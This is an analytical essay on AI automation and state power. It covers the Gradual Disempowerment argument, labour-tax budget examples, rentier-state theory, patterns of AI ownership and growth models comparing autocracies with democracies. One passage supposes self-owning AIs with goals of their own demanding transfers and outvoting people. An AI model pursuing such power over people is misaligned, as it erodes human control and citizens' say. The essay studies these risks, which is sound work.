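*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from two ways people influence the institutions they live under. Some influence is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy. But people also have influence because governments and companies can't function without them. Citizens can evade taxes, officials can work slowly, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

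Their argument about the state has six steps:

1. AI does a growing share of the work, so taxes on its profits supply a growing share of revenue.
2. The state depends less on its citizens' skills and on their willingness to pay.
3. It automates its offices, police and army, because rival states are doing so, because machines cost less, and because machines don't take bribes or build up followings of their own.
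4. The people who might have refused an order are no longer there, and surveillance lets the state stop protests before they grow.
5. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and to tell them what the law is, and citizens find it harder to understand or challenge decisions.
6. Taking away citizens' rights now costs the state little, so those rights are less secure.

People could lose power to AI without anyone planning it. In Drago and Laine's account, the people who control AI gain power as everyone else loses it. Kulveit and colleagues think that even those people could lose control, because a leader who insisted that humans make decisions would fall behind leaders who let machines make them. The process could also begin before AI can do the work. Students and employers who expect a job to disappear invest less in the skills for it, which gives companies another reason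 to automate it.

The evidence for the step about taxes comes mainly from rentier states, so both arguments rely on the record of oil countries. The step about soldiers and police has no real precedent, since every past dictator needed armed men who could turn against him. Goldstein and Salib note that technology might also make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens to buy, which would give rulers more reason to fear their citizens.

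### How much do governments depend on work now?

Kulveit and colleagues write that the American labour share has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. On the official measure, it has now fallen to 52.8 percent, its lowest level (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A broader measure from the Commerce Department, which counts pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

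Most of the decline in US workers' share of national income came before modern AI. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts workers' share of nonfarm business income, which has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Economists disagree about the causes. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record their income.

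The economist Paul Krugman expects AI to speed up the decline, mainly through investment. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he explains that data centres are taking money away from housing and factories, which employ far more people for each dollar invested. He predicts slower wage growth, and perhaps falling wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

Governments in rich countries still get much of their revenue from taxes on work. *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (OECD, 2025) puts total taxes in the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries at an average of 33.7 percent of national income in 2023, including 8.8 percent from social security contributions and 0.5 percent from payroll taxes. Income tax on employees' pay added another 6.0 percent in the 29 countries that could separate it from tax on other income, according to a companion study (OECD, 2025). Taxes on work therefore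 came to about 15 percent of national income, or roughly 45 percent of all tax revenue. These totals are approximate because they combine averages from two groups of countries.

Taxes on company profits made up only 11.9 percent of revenue. Personal income tax on dividends, interest and other capital income was just 0.5 percent of national income.

These averages hide large differences between countries. Denmark raised 57 percent of its revenue from personal income tax and Chile 9 percent. Poor and middle-income countries get more than half of their tax revenue from goods and services, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. Automation would still reduce their revenue, because people who lose their wages buy less.

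So far, governments have been relying more on taxes from workers. Total taxes reached a record 34.1 percent of national income in 2024, and OECD (2025) attributes part of the rise to higher effective tax rates on labour. Pensions and health care are especially exposed to a fall in labour income, which is the main source of funding for social protection in most of the countries in OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026).

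### A budget that loses half its labour taxes

In a hypothetical country with a national income of 100 and the average OECD tax system, workers receive 50, close to the American share, and pay 30 percent of it, or 15, in labour taxes. If automation halves total pay to 25 and the other 25 becomes company profit, while national income stays the same, labour taxes fall to 7.5.

To keep its spending unchanged, the government has to collect 7.5 from the extra 25 of profit, which is the same 30 percent rate it charged on wages. But workers have also lost 17.5 in take-home pay. Replacing half of that would cost another 8.75 and raise the tax rate on the extra profit to 65 percent, and replacing all of it would raise the rate to 100 percent.

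| Source of revenue | Before | After, with no help for workers | After, replacing half of lost take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Taxes on company profits | 3.8 | 11.3 | 20.1 |
| Taxes on goods and services | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Other taxes | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 33.7 | 33.7 | 42.5 |
| Share from work | 45% | 22% | 18% |
| Share from profits | 11% | 34% | 47% |

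The calculation optimistically assumes that people keep buying as much as before and that all the new profit stays in the country. However, it leaves out growth. If AI also made the economy 50 percent larger, and all the growth went to profits, the extra profit would be 75 instead of 25. A tax of about 22 percent on that profit would then cover both the lost revenue and half of the lost pay, as long as other spending did not rise. How easily a country could support its former workers therefore depends heavily on how much AI enlarges the economy.

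Drago and Laine propose testing whether the intelligence curse has begun by looking for countries whose revenue resembles that of Norway, which gets about 30 percent from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 percent. The country in the example would exceed Norway's 30 percent after losing half of its labour taxes. But the test is a poor guide to whether a government neglects its people. Colombia raised 32 percent of its tax revenue from company profits in 2023 and Ireland 22 percent, and both remained democracies.

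### Would a tax on AI make a rentier state?

Goldstein and Salib think Kulveit and colleagues misapply the theory of rentier states. Beblawi's theory covers countries that live on rent from abroad, where few people help produce the rent and the government receives it. The Gulf states own their oil, so they don't have to persuade anyone to hand over the revenue. If private citizens owned the AI, a government would have to tax them, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down their machines. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a strike, and think it matters little whether a government relies on citizens for taxes on their work or on their capital.

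The oil record supports their point about ownership, since oil visibly harmed democracy only after governments took over the foreign companies' assets, although other things changed in those years too. Their point about foreign rent is weaker. Beblawi excluded domestic rent because people in the country still have to work to produce it. If machines did that work, people would not be needed, even if all the rent were domestic. A country whose companies sold AI services abroad would also receive foreign rent.

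Goldstein and Salib also doubt that people's work will become worthless. If there is more valuable work than AIs can do, it may be profitable to leave some jobs to people, even if an AI could do them better. Wages could then be high, because using an AI for those jobs would mean taking it away from more valuable work. But wages could fall below what people need to live if AIs and people competed for the same land and energy.

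### Four ways to own AI

Goldstein and Salib name four possible patterns of ownership, and say democratic politics could be extremely different in each.

**The government owns one dominant system.** This case most resembles a Gulf oil state. The government would receive the income directly and could reward its supporters without relying on taxes. Voters could still remove an elected government, as they can in Norway, but an autocrat would lose one of his main reasons to bargain with anyone.

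If a handful of companies owned similar AI systems and competed fiercely, the government would need their taxes, which would give the companies' owners influence over it. Competition might keep prices so low that the companies made little profit. Most of the gains would then go to their customers and to the owners of things that remained scarce, such as chips, land and power stations, so a tax aimed only at AI companies would raise less than hoped.

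**Many cheap models do most of the valuable work, and a large part of the population owns them.** A government would have to collect taxes from millions of owners, as it now does from millions of workers, and would find their property hard to seize. But a person with a free model and no other property might still be poor. If everyone can run the same software, nobody can charge much for it, and the income goes to whoever owns the computers and the electricity supply.

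If billions of AI systems owned themselves and sold their labour to pay for energy and computing power, a government would tax the AIs and have reason to listen to them instead of to people. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AIs with goals of their own might restrain a ruler by demanding transfers and coming into conflict with him. That could protect people if the AIs wanted things similar to what people want, but they might not. AIs could also outvote people because they are easy to copy, so Goldstein and Salib consider limiting their combined share of the vote.

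A country can move from one pattern to another. If seizures of AI resembled oil nationalisations, autocrats would be most likely to seize the most profitable private AI.

### An oil field and a data centre

Whether a government could profit from seizing AI depends on how the machines differ from an oil field.

| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | The field can't move | Data centres can't easily move, but owners can copy a model to another country and build the next data centre there |
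| Wear | A large field can produce for many decades | Companies usually write off their servers within about six years |
| Improvement | Oil from an old field sells as well as oil from a new one | A model loses value as rivals release better ones |
| Foreign suppliers | Equipment and engineers are available from many countries | One Taiwanese company makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company sells |
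| Seizure | A government can take the field and hire people to run it | A government can take the buildings and copy the model, but both soon lose value |
| Exhaustion | The field eventually runs dry | AI can go on producing as long as someone supplies chips and power |

Seizing AI would be a poor choice for a ruler who only wants to collect the income, because chips wear out and models need improving. Nationalised oil fields kept producing, but a ruler who seized a data centre and bought nothing new would have old chips and an outdated model within a few years. He would need new investment and good engineers, at least until AI could design its own successors and run the industry without human engineers.

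Foreign suppliers would also restrain a ruler. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it could do the same to a smaller country far more easily. But a supplier might care only about being paid or about keeping the chips from its enemies, so a ruler's dependence on foreign suppliers would not necessarily help the country's citizens.

Many countries would buy AI rather than own it. If a German company replaced its staff with an American AI service, Germany would lose the taxes on their wages, and part of the profit would go to the United States. In the budget example, the government could not tax any profit that left the country. These countries might end up more like oil importers than like Kuwait, with governments that badly needed whatever revenue their people could still provide.

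### Would a few owners protect everyone else?

A government that depends on a few owners has a reason to protect them. English landowners and merchants gained power over the king, but workers did not. While striking workers usually want higher pay for people like themselves, an AI owner who threatened to shut down would probably want lower taxes, which would leave less money for everyone else.

Ireland shows how a large taxpayer can influence even a democracy. In 2016 the European Commission ordered the Irish government to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid taxes from Apple. The government relied on American companies for jobs and revenue, and it went to court to avoid receiving the money. It lost in 2024. Irish voters could change their government throughout, but its reliance on a few companies affected what it was willing to tax.

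Goldstein and Salib's second answer doesn't depend on the owners' goodwill. In a democracy, a leader needs the support of about half the voters. If one private company owned all the AI, its owners would have very few votes, so a politician could gain support by taxing the company heavily or seizing it and sharing out the proceeds. They expect this redistribution to be stable as long as a small minority of voters produces most of the country's output. It would also let ordinary people buy shares in AI, so the government would come to depend on more of its citizens. Ordinary people would still have money to spend and would remain the economy's main customers, which addresses the fear that markets would stop producing what people want.

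This answer is hard to reconcile with the first. Owners who can force a government to listen by withholding taxes can use the same threat against a majority that wants to tax them. If the majority wins and seizes the company, the government will own the AI and, like the Gulf rulers, no longer need taxpayers. Elections would then be the only protection left. Norway shows that elections can be enough, but its government has always needed its people's taxes as well.

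### Could voters still tax the owners?

Goldstein and Salib point out that democracies have long kept high tax rates on their highest earners. By contrast, most OECD countries cut their company tax rates substantially after the mid-1980s, according to the OECD, but they often offset the cuts by closing loopholes. Company taxes rose from 2.1 percent of national income in 1965 to 3.8 percent in 2023. Democracies can evidently tax companies that are able to move, but they have never had to raise as much from them as the budget example requires.

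Wealth also buys political influence. Krugman argues that a falling labour share strengthens oligarchy, by which he means the political and financial dominance of a small class of extremely wealthy people. He notes in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026) that AI has arrived when wealth and political power are already very unequal, unlike in 1950s America. Voters would have the best chance of passing the necessary taxes while most of them still have jobs and before the owners become richer.

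Redistribution would be easier to justify if the economy no longer needed everyone's work. Economists usually object to high taxes and generous benefits because these discourage people from working, but that harm would mostly disappear. A government could then give everyone an income without worrying that some would stay at home.

Taxes on AI profits could still discourage investment, however. A standard formula gives the tax rate that raises the most revenue:

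highest-revenue tax rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e)

Here e is the percentage by which owners' reported income rises when they keep 1 percent more of each dollar they earn. If e is zero, the government can raise the rate almost to 100 percent without losing revenue. If e is 0.5, revenue peaks at a rate of 67 percent, and if e is 2, it peaks at 33 percent. The 65 percent tax in the budget example would therefore raise less revenue than a somewhat lower rate if e were above about 0.54.

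Nobody knows what e would be for AI. It would be low for profits that come from owning something scarce and immovable, such as land beside a power station. It would be higher for new data centres, which companies can build in another country. Countries could lower e by agreeing on a common minimum tax. But even if no company could move abroad, a heavy tax would leave less profit to reinvest. Goldstein and Salib accept that seizing or heavily regulating an AI company would slow growth. A democracy that supported its former workers could therefore grow more slowly than an autocracy that spent the same money on more machines.

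## Could an autocracy that forces high investment outgrow a freer country?

For decades the Soviet government forced its people to consume less so that it could invest more in machines and factories. The economy grew quickly in the 1950s, but growth then slowed for thirty years, even though the country invested a growing share of its output. One explanation is that there were too few workers to make good use of all the new equipment. If AI and robots could do that work, a ruler who forced high investment might keep growth going, and a freer country whose citizens chose to consume more might fall behind.

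### Why more machines stopped helping

A typist gains a lot from a first typewriter and almost nothing from a third. But wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, so a country that invests a fixed share of its output eventually reaches a point where all the investment is used to replace worn-out equipment. After that, output per worker grows only as fast as technology improves.

Raising investment still speeds up growth for a time. In the standard growth model, with a third of national income going to capital, a country that raises investment from 25 to 45 percent of output ends up about 34 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. This takes decades, after which growth returns to its old rate.

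Soviet growth followed roughly this path. By Western estimates, output per worker grew by 6 percent a year in the 1950s, 3 percent in the 1960s, 2 percent in the 1970s and 1 percent in the 1980s. The share of output invested more than doubled between 1950 and 1987.

Weitzman (1970), in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution*, traced the slowdown in Soviet growth to how poorly capital replaced labour. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, came to the same conclusion with later data. They found that technology and efficiency improved at a roughly constant rate from 1950 to 1987, while each extra unit of capital added less output than the last. Once they allowed for investment and schooling, Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world. Japan and South Korea also relied heavily on adding capital, but the returns fell less sharply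 there.

This result is less secure than it looks. In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare (2008) found a statistical error and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), but said that a modified model still showed capital replacing labour poorly. A more basic difficulty is that national totals look much the same whether new machines add little output because there are too few workers to run them or because the planner bought the wrong ones. Some other estimates do find that Soviet productivity stopped growing after about 1970, which would fit the second explanation.

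Kukić (2024), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, tried to measure the efficiency of Soviet labour and capital separately. Labour efficiency rose strongly for most of the postwar period and moved towards the American level. Capital efficiency fell, and buildings accounted for most of the decline. Kukić suggests that labour shortages and poor investment policy left many unfinished buildings idle.

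Robots could have finished and staffed some of those buildings, but they would not have stopped a ministry from starting more projects than it could complete. How far AI could rescue the Soviet strategy therefore depends on how much of the failure came from a shortage of workers rather than bad decisions, which nobody has measured well.

### What changes when machines replace workers easily

Economists describe the difference with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

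Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital keeps growing while the number of workers stays the same.

- If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so K^ρ shrinks towards zero. Output approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × L, a ceiling that only more or better labour can raise.
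- If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so K^ρ grows without limit and the term for labour hardly matters. Output approaches a^(1/ρ) × K, which means that each extra machine goes on adding about the same amount.

At exactly 1, output has no ceiling, but each extra machine still adds less than the one before. The table gives the results for one worker when a is 0.5. The workers' share is the part of output that would go to wages in a competitive market.

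| Capital per worker | Output if σ = 0.5 | Workers' share | Output if σ = 2 | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 4.33 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 30.25 | 9% |
| No limit | Approaches 2 | Approaches 100% | Keeps growing, at 0.25 per unit of capital | Approaches 0% |

A ruler who forces people to save gets very little in the second column, but in the fourth he can keep the economy growing for as long as he keeps them saving.

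Present-day economies are closer to the second column. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and put today's elasticity at 1 or less. Rich countries have kept growing only because new technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year. Trammell adds in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that inventors mostly try to save labour rather than capital, which would make little sense if labour were not the scarcer of the two.

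### If AI could do every job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen if computers could do each kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. It divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Growth cannot do without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or moving goods. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, literature and hospitality.

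Suppose at first that only people do some piece of bottleneck work. As computing power grows, everything else expands and this work becomes scarcer, so its price rises. Eventually it pays to spend computing power on it, and the same happens to every other bottleneck. People may still do some of this work alongside the machines, but they no longer limit how much of it gets done. Leaving aside a small term for supplementary work, output is then:

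Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everything people do, and A is the output from each unit. Before full automation, people and computers multiply each other's usefulness, but afterwards their contributions add up, so output is A × (Q + H). H is fixed as long as the population is, so output eventually grows at the same rate as Q. Workers receive at most H ÷ (Q + H) of the total, which is half if Q equals H and 1 percent if Q is 99 times as large. Wages stop rising with the economy, but they do not fall to zero, and Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before AI.

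The world is far from that point. According to Trammell and Korinek, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could do about as much computation as 10 million human brains, and this capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would take about another seven years to match the brains of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. Replacing those workers would also require software as efficient as the brain and robots for physical work.

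Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given and does not ask who pays for it. In a country where machines could build more machines without workers, the answer would be whoever saves. Trammell and Korinek give the rule:

growth = s × A − d

Here s is the share of output the country invests, A is now output per unit of capital of any kind, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Under the old conditions, A fell as capital accumulated, until s × A was only just enough to replace the capital that wore out. Under the new conditions, A stays constant, so a country that invests more grows faster permanently.

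A RAND Corporation simulation supports the same conclusion. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared an economy where AI only assists people with one where AI agents can replace them, from 2025 to 2045. The second grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. The two strongest predictors of the size of this gap were the share of output invested in computing and the number of agents a given amount of computing could run. The simulation did not compare forms of government, and its result assumes that developers make the agents safe.

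### A free country and a closed one

Two hypothetical countries have the same amount of capital. Each produces 0.33 units of output a year per unit of capital, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. People and firms in the free country choose to invest 25 percent of its output, while the ruler of the closed country forces it to invest 45 percent.

free country: 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05 = 3.3 percent growth

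closed country: 0.45 × 0.33 − 0.05 = 9.9 percent growth

After 25 years the free country's economy is 2.2 times its original size and the closed country's is 10.5 times. After about five years the closed country even has more left over to consume, although the ruler decides whether its people receive any of it. If the closed country had started with only a quarter of the free country's capital, it would catch up in about 22 years.

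The gap of 6.6 percentage points is much larger than anything in the historical evidence. Democracy probably adds 0.4 to 0.7 points a year to growth, and only for a few decades.

The closed country loses its lead if its capital is much less productive than the free country's. The two grow at the same rate when 0.45 × A in the closed country equals 0.25 × A in the free one, which happens when the closed country's capital is 25 ÷ 45, or about 56 percent, as productive. At 80 percent, the closed country would still grow by 6.9 percent a year, and at 40 percent it would grow by 0.9 percent.

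The 5 percent rate of wear is too low for an economy full of computers. Trammell cites a finding that graphics chips, the kind that run most AI, lose 30 percent of their value a year. If all capital wore out that quickly, both countries in the example would shrink. For the free country to grow by 3.3 percent again, each unit of capital would have to produce 1.33 units of output a year, and the closed country would then grow by nearly 30 percent. The break-even point would still be 56 percent, but falling below it would slow the closed country's growth more. With capital half as productive as the free country's, the closed country would grow by 2.4 percent under the original assumptions and not at all with the faster wear.

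### Waste would matter more than it used to

A closed country has to be very inefficient overall to fall below 56 percent, but two moderate failings can combine to bring it to that level. If a third of its investment goes into idle buildings and useless projects, and the rest is five-sixths as productive as investment in the free country, the two countries grow equally fast. The Soviet record makes losses of that size plausible, but they aren't inevitable, since South Korea invested heavily under military rule and became rich.

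Trammell doubts that a state that owned all the capital would have to plan centrally. It could let AI entrepreneurs compete, set prices and try out products while it collected the profits. That might avoid many of the Soviet planners' mistakes. But the ruler would have to let losing ventures close, including any his allies controlled.

Good institutions would also matter more in such an economy. Today, a country that wastes a tenth of its investment becomes poorer, but its growth does not slow forever. If growth came from capital alone, the same waste would lower growth every year. In the example, making the free country's capital 10 percent more productive would add 0.8 points to its annual growth, slightly more than the upper estimate for democracy. So if secure property, open entry and a critical press make capital more productive, full automation could increase the growth advantage they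 bring. But an autocrat can order higher investment, which would also raise growth permanently.

### Would the free country really invest less?

Economist Philip Trammell's essay gives the main reason to think autocracies could outgrow democracies. While growth depends on labour-saving technology, a fall in the saving rate lowers the growth rate only temporarily. Once capital drives growth, the effect lasts, so a country that consumes more than its rival falls further behind every year. Trammell discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies in a March 2026 interview, Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*. Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill also discussed a possible authoritarian advantage in an economy where machines build machines, in a January 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*.

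But autocracies do not usually invest more. Acemoglu and colleagues found that investment, if anything, rose after countries became democratic, and Blattman and colleagues found less private investment under one-man rule on one measure. A dictator can spend the money on many other things, as in the oil states. Easterly and Fischer found tentative evidence that military spending added to the Soviet slowdown. The example describes an unusually disciplined autocracy, like China after 1978, and that discipline has to last through changes of ruler.

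Automation might also raise investment in the free country without coercion. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages save less of their income than people who live mainly on capital. Suppose wage earners invest 10 percent of their income and owners of capital invest 45 percent. If workers get 57 percent of national income, the country invests 25 percent of it. If automation then reduces the workers' share to nothing, the country invests 45 percent, the same as the closed country.

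In that case the free country keeps up by leaving nearly all its income with the owners of capital. If voters tax the owners to support everyone else, and the recipients spend most of the money, investment falls again. This conflict between growth and sharing is stronger in a democracy than in a dictatorship because the people who want a share can vote.

How much a tax slows growth depends partly on its design. Trammell argues that in an economy that grows through capital alone, a flat tax on consumption that pays everyone an equal sum would not discourage saving, because it falls equally on spending now and spending later. A tax on capital would discourage saving and so slow growth. Trammell accepts this and still favours taxing capital, because a flat consumption tax would let ownership become ever more concentrated.

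### Investors can leave

Both countries in the example invest only their own savings. But investors can also send money abroad, and those who fear that a ruler will seize their property have a reason to do so. If the two economies are the same size and owners move 10 percent of the closed country's output into the free country each year, both end up investing 35 percent and the lead disappears. The ruler can ban such transfers, but his own officials and business allies are often the people best placed to evade the ban. He can also invest through the state, which doesn't require private investors to trust him, but he then depends on those officials to spend the money well.

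Trammell expects capital to become more mobile after full automation. Owners rarely move equipment, but they can put each year's new investment in another country. If capital earns 5 percent a year and owners reinvest all the earnings, they can give one country twice as much capital as another in around a decade by redirecting new investment. At 100 percent a year, this takes one year. A factory without workers could also go almost anywhere, including places with few people or poor schools.

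This mobility won't always favour free countries, because owners want low taxes as well as safety. A democracy that taxed them at 65 percent to support its former workers, as in the earlier budget example, could lose them to an autocracy with low taxes and reliable courts. Singapore has long attracted foreign firms despite having little political competition. Countries could prevent such moves by agreeing on a common tax, but Trammell thinks agreement would become harder, partly because a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow the others and ignore their sanctions.

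### Land, energy and chips

Machines also need things that investment cannot easily multiply, such as land, minerals and sites for power stations. If these were as hard to replace as labour has been, they would eventually stop growth everywhere, whatever a ruler did. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is distant. Payments for natural resources make up less than 5 percent of world income, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground.

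They prefer to model a milder limit, in which a shortage of land slows growth without stopping it. Forced investment then no longer raises the growth rate forever. As in the standard model, it makes the country richer by a certain factor and then loses its effect on growth. In models of this type, the factor for a rise in investment from 25 to 45 percent is:

(45 ÷ 25)^(c ÷ (1 − c))

where c is the share of income that goes to capital the country can keep adding to. The rest goes to whatever it cannot add, which today is mostly labour.

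| Share of income going to things the country can't add | How much richer forced investment eventually makes it |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds (roughly labour's share today) | 1.3 times |
| One-half | 1.8 times |
| One-quarter | 5.8 times |
| One-twentieth (natural resources only) | About 70,000 times |

The gain behind the last figure would take many decades to build up, and the resource share would probably rise long before then, so the figure is not a forecast. But the table shows that the argument holds even without perfect conditions. The closed country's lead would be temporary in all four rows, but in the bottom one it would last so long that its rivals could hardly tell it from a permanent lead. Forced investment would be a large but not overwhelming advantage if a quarter of income still went to land or people.

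Chips are a more immediate limit than land. An autocracy that saves 45 percent of output still has to buy the best chips abroad, and American export restrictions force Chinese firms to use less capable ones or pay more for the same computing power. If a country's money bought only half as much computing as its rival's, its investment in AI would fall below the 56 percent threshold, however much it saved. This limit protects free countries only while they control the supply, and a large country could escape it by learning to make comparable chips.

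### Work that still needs people

If some bottleneck work still requires people, the first half of the production-function table applies, and adding machines soon raises output very little. Growth then depends on how quickly a country automates the remaining tasks. Trammell and Korinek show that output can keep growing exponentially if a constant fraction of those tasks is automated each year, because the same workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. A country that forces investment to grow faster than it can automate ends up with equipment it can't use well, as the Soviet Union did.

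Some jobs may stay human for a long time. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, lists yoga teaching, sport, and the final steps in approving an American green card as examples. It projects growth of about 18 percent a year under full automation, based on a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. By Restrepo's definition, a legal requirement for a human signature on every new power station would hold back such growth, but a yoga teacher would not, because the economy can expand without more yoga.

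A ruler who values power over his people's comfort needs less automation than this suggests. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build machines but consumer services still need workers. Capital then grows as fast as in the worked example, while consumption grows more slowly. A closed country could build large numbers of factories, power stations and weapons while remaining short of nurses and teachers, and its official growth rate would understate how fast the state was gaining power.

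In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell argues that once new products are possible, we can infer little from economic theory alone about how full automation would affect measured growth, because people might shift their spending to new goods that machines can't yet produce in quantity. But he thinks this is unlikely to hold growth back permanently.

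Free countries may automate more slowly because the people who would lose their jobs can organise. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy* describes how striking American dockworkers demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get it, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after striking for nearly five months in 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen expects much more opposition once AI visibly changes people's lives. An autocrat can ban strikes, but one who fears a revolt may be just as reluctant to put millions of people out of work.

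### Investment today

American spending on computing has surged recently without the government forcing anyone to save. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at about $0.5 trillion in 2024, less than 2 percent of the economy. Private companies could therefore increase it several times over without the country saving more, though they would have to take the money from other uses. Krugman thinks data centres are already drawing investment away from housing and factories.

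China resembles the closed country in the example more than any other large economy. It has invested roughly 40 percent of its national income for most of the past two decades, about twice the American share, and it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. But its growth has fallen from around 10 percent a year in the 2000s to around 5 percent, so each point of growth now takes about twice as much investment. Falling returns are expected while machines still need workers. If AI were starting to change that, extra investment would begin to produce more growth instead of less, and there is no sign of this yet in China's national figures.

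The Gulf states have money and energy but few AI companies. Trammell notes that American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and its neighbours because of their oil rather than their workers. This is an early example of capital moving from a free country to autocracies, even though their rulers face few legal limits. The host governments gain tax revenue and influence, while the American owners keep the profits and the American government can still restrict the supply of chips.

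In the United States, the main political obstacle to building data centres is local opposition. In November 2026 voters rejected data centres in local ballots, a choice that residents of Abu Dhabi or Guizhou do not have. A town may have good reasons to refuse, and a few refusals have little national effect because the developer can often build in another town. The effect would be larger if most places with enough land and power refused, or if Congress made refusal national policy. In the worked example, a free country's growth would fall from 3.3 to 1.6 percent a year if its voters blocked a fifth of its investment.

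## Does discovery still need a free society when machines do the research?

A ruler can force his country to invest in more of the machines it already has, but somebody still has to invent better ones. Many economists think free countries have their clearest advantage in invention, because inventors need to question accepted ideas and start firms that ruin established ones. AI already does part of the research at American AI companies. If AI did nearly all research, a closed country could manage with fewer free scientists, but its ruler would still have to let new products put his allies out of business.

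### Why invention seemed to need freedom

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that knowledge grows when people propose bold ideas and others try to refute them, so science does best where anyone may criticise anyone. Soviet biology is the usual example of what happens when they can't. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and had Stalin's support. The country's leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison in 1943, and in 1948 the government suppressed genetics altogether.

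Yet the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into orbit. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, contrasts these successes with Soviet computing. Planners could manage standardised work, but they did badly when nobody knew which technology would succeed. Zelenograd, their planned centre for microelectronics, fell behind Silicon Valley, where many firms tried different approaches.

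Scientists could also be a political danger. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. A ruler who needed physicists had to employ people trained to question authority.

A new idea also needs a firm that can sell it. Aghion and Bircan (2017) argue in *The Middle Income Trap from a Schumpeterian Perspective* that democracy helps by making it harder for established firms to keep newcomers out with bribes and political pressure, and harder for anyone to seize a successful inventor's profits. They add that rulers sometimes oppose an invention because it threatens their own power as well as their friends' profits.

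### Catching up and inventing

Protecting established firms can suit a poor country. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2002) models an economy whose managers both copy foreign technology and invent their own. Copying takes large investments, which big, old firms can make even under mediocre managers. Inventing depends more on finding the best managers and replacing the others. As a country approaches the technological frontier, it has less to copy, so choosing good managers matters more.

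A simplified version of the model is:

closeness next year = c + n × closeness this year

Closeness is the country's productivity as a share of the frontier's. The number c is what it gains by copying, and n measures how well its own inventing keeps up with the frontier's growth. Suppose that protecting established firms gives c = 0.06 and n = 0.90, while open competition gives c = 0.02 and n = 0.98. A country that starts at 20 percent of the frontier then develops as follows:

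| After | Always protects | Always competes | Protects, then opens up at about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 46% | 35% | 46% |
| 25 years | 57% | 52% | 61% |
| 50 years | 60% | 71% | 76% |

Protection works better until a country is halfway to the frontier, after which competition works better. A country that never opens up to competition stops catching up at 60 percent of the frontier, or 0.06 ÷ (1 − 0.90). Opening up can be difficult because protection creates rich firms, which can bribe politicians to keep it.

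Some evidence supports this pattern. According to Aghion and Bircan, the same three economists studied more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. Near the frontier, growth fell faster in less open countries, and barriers to new firms did more harm. In British data, stronger competition led firms near the frontier to innovate more, apparently to escape their rivals, but could discourage firms far behind. Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi similarly found in *Democracy, Technology, and Growth* (2007) that political rights went with faster growth in a country's more advanced sectors, but made no difference or did harm in sectors far from the frontier. They also found that democracies had much lower barriers to new firms.

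Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy raised growth no more in richer countries than in poorer ones. This fits less well, but few of the countries that democratised in their data were near the frontier.

China's boom is also consistent with the model. China's income per person rose from 5 percent of the American level in 1980 to almost 25 percent in 2015, and in the model, a protected economy can catch up quickly over that range.

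### Do democracies innovate more?

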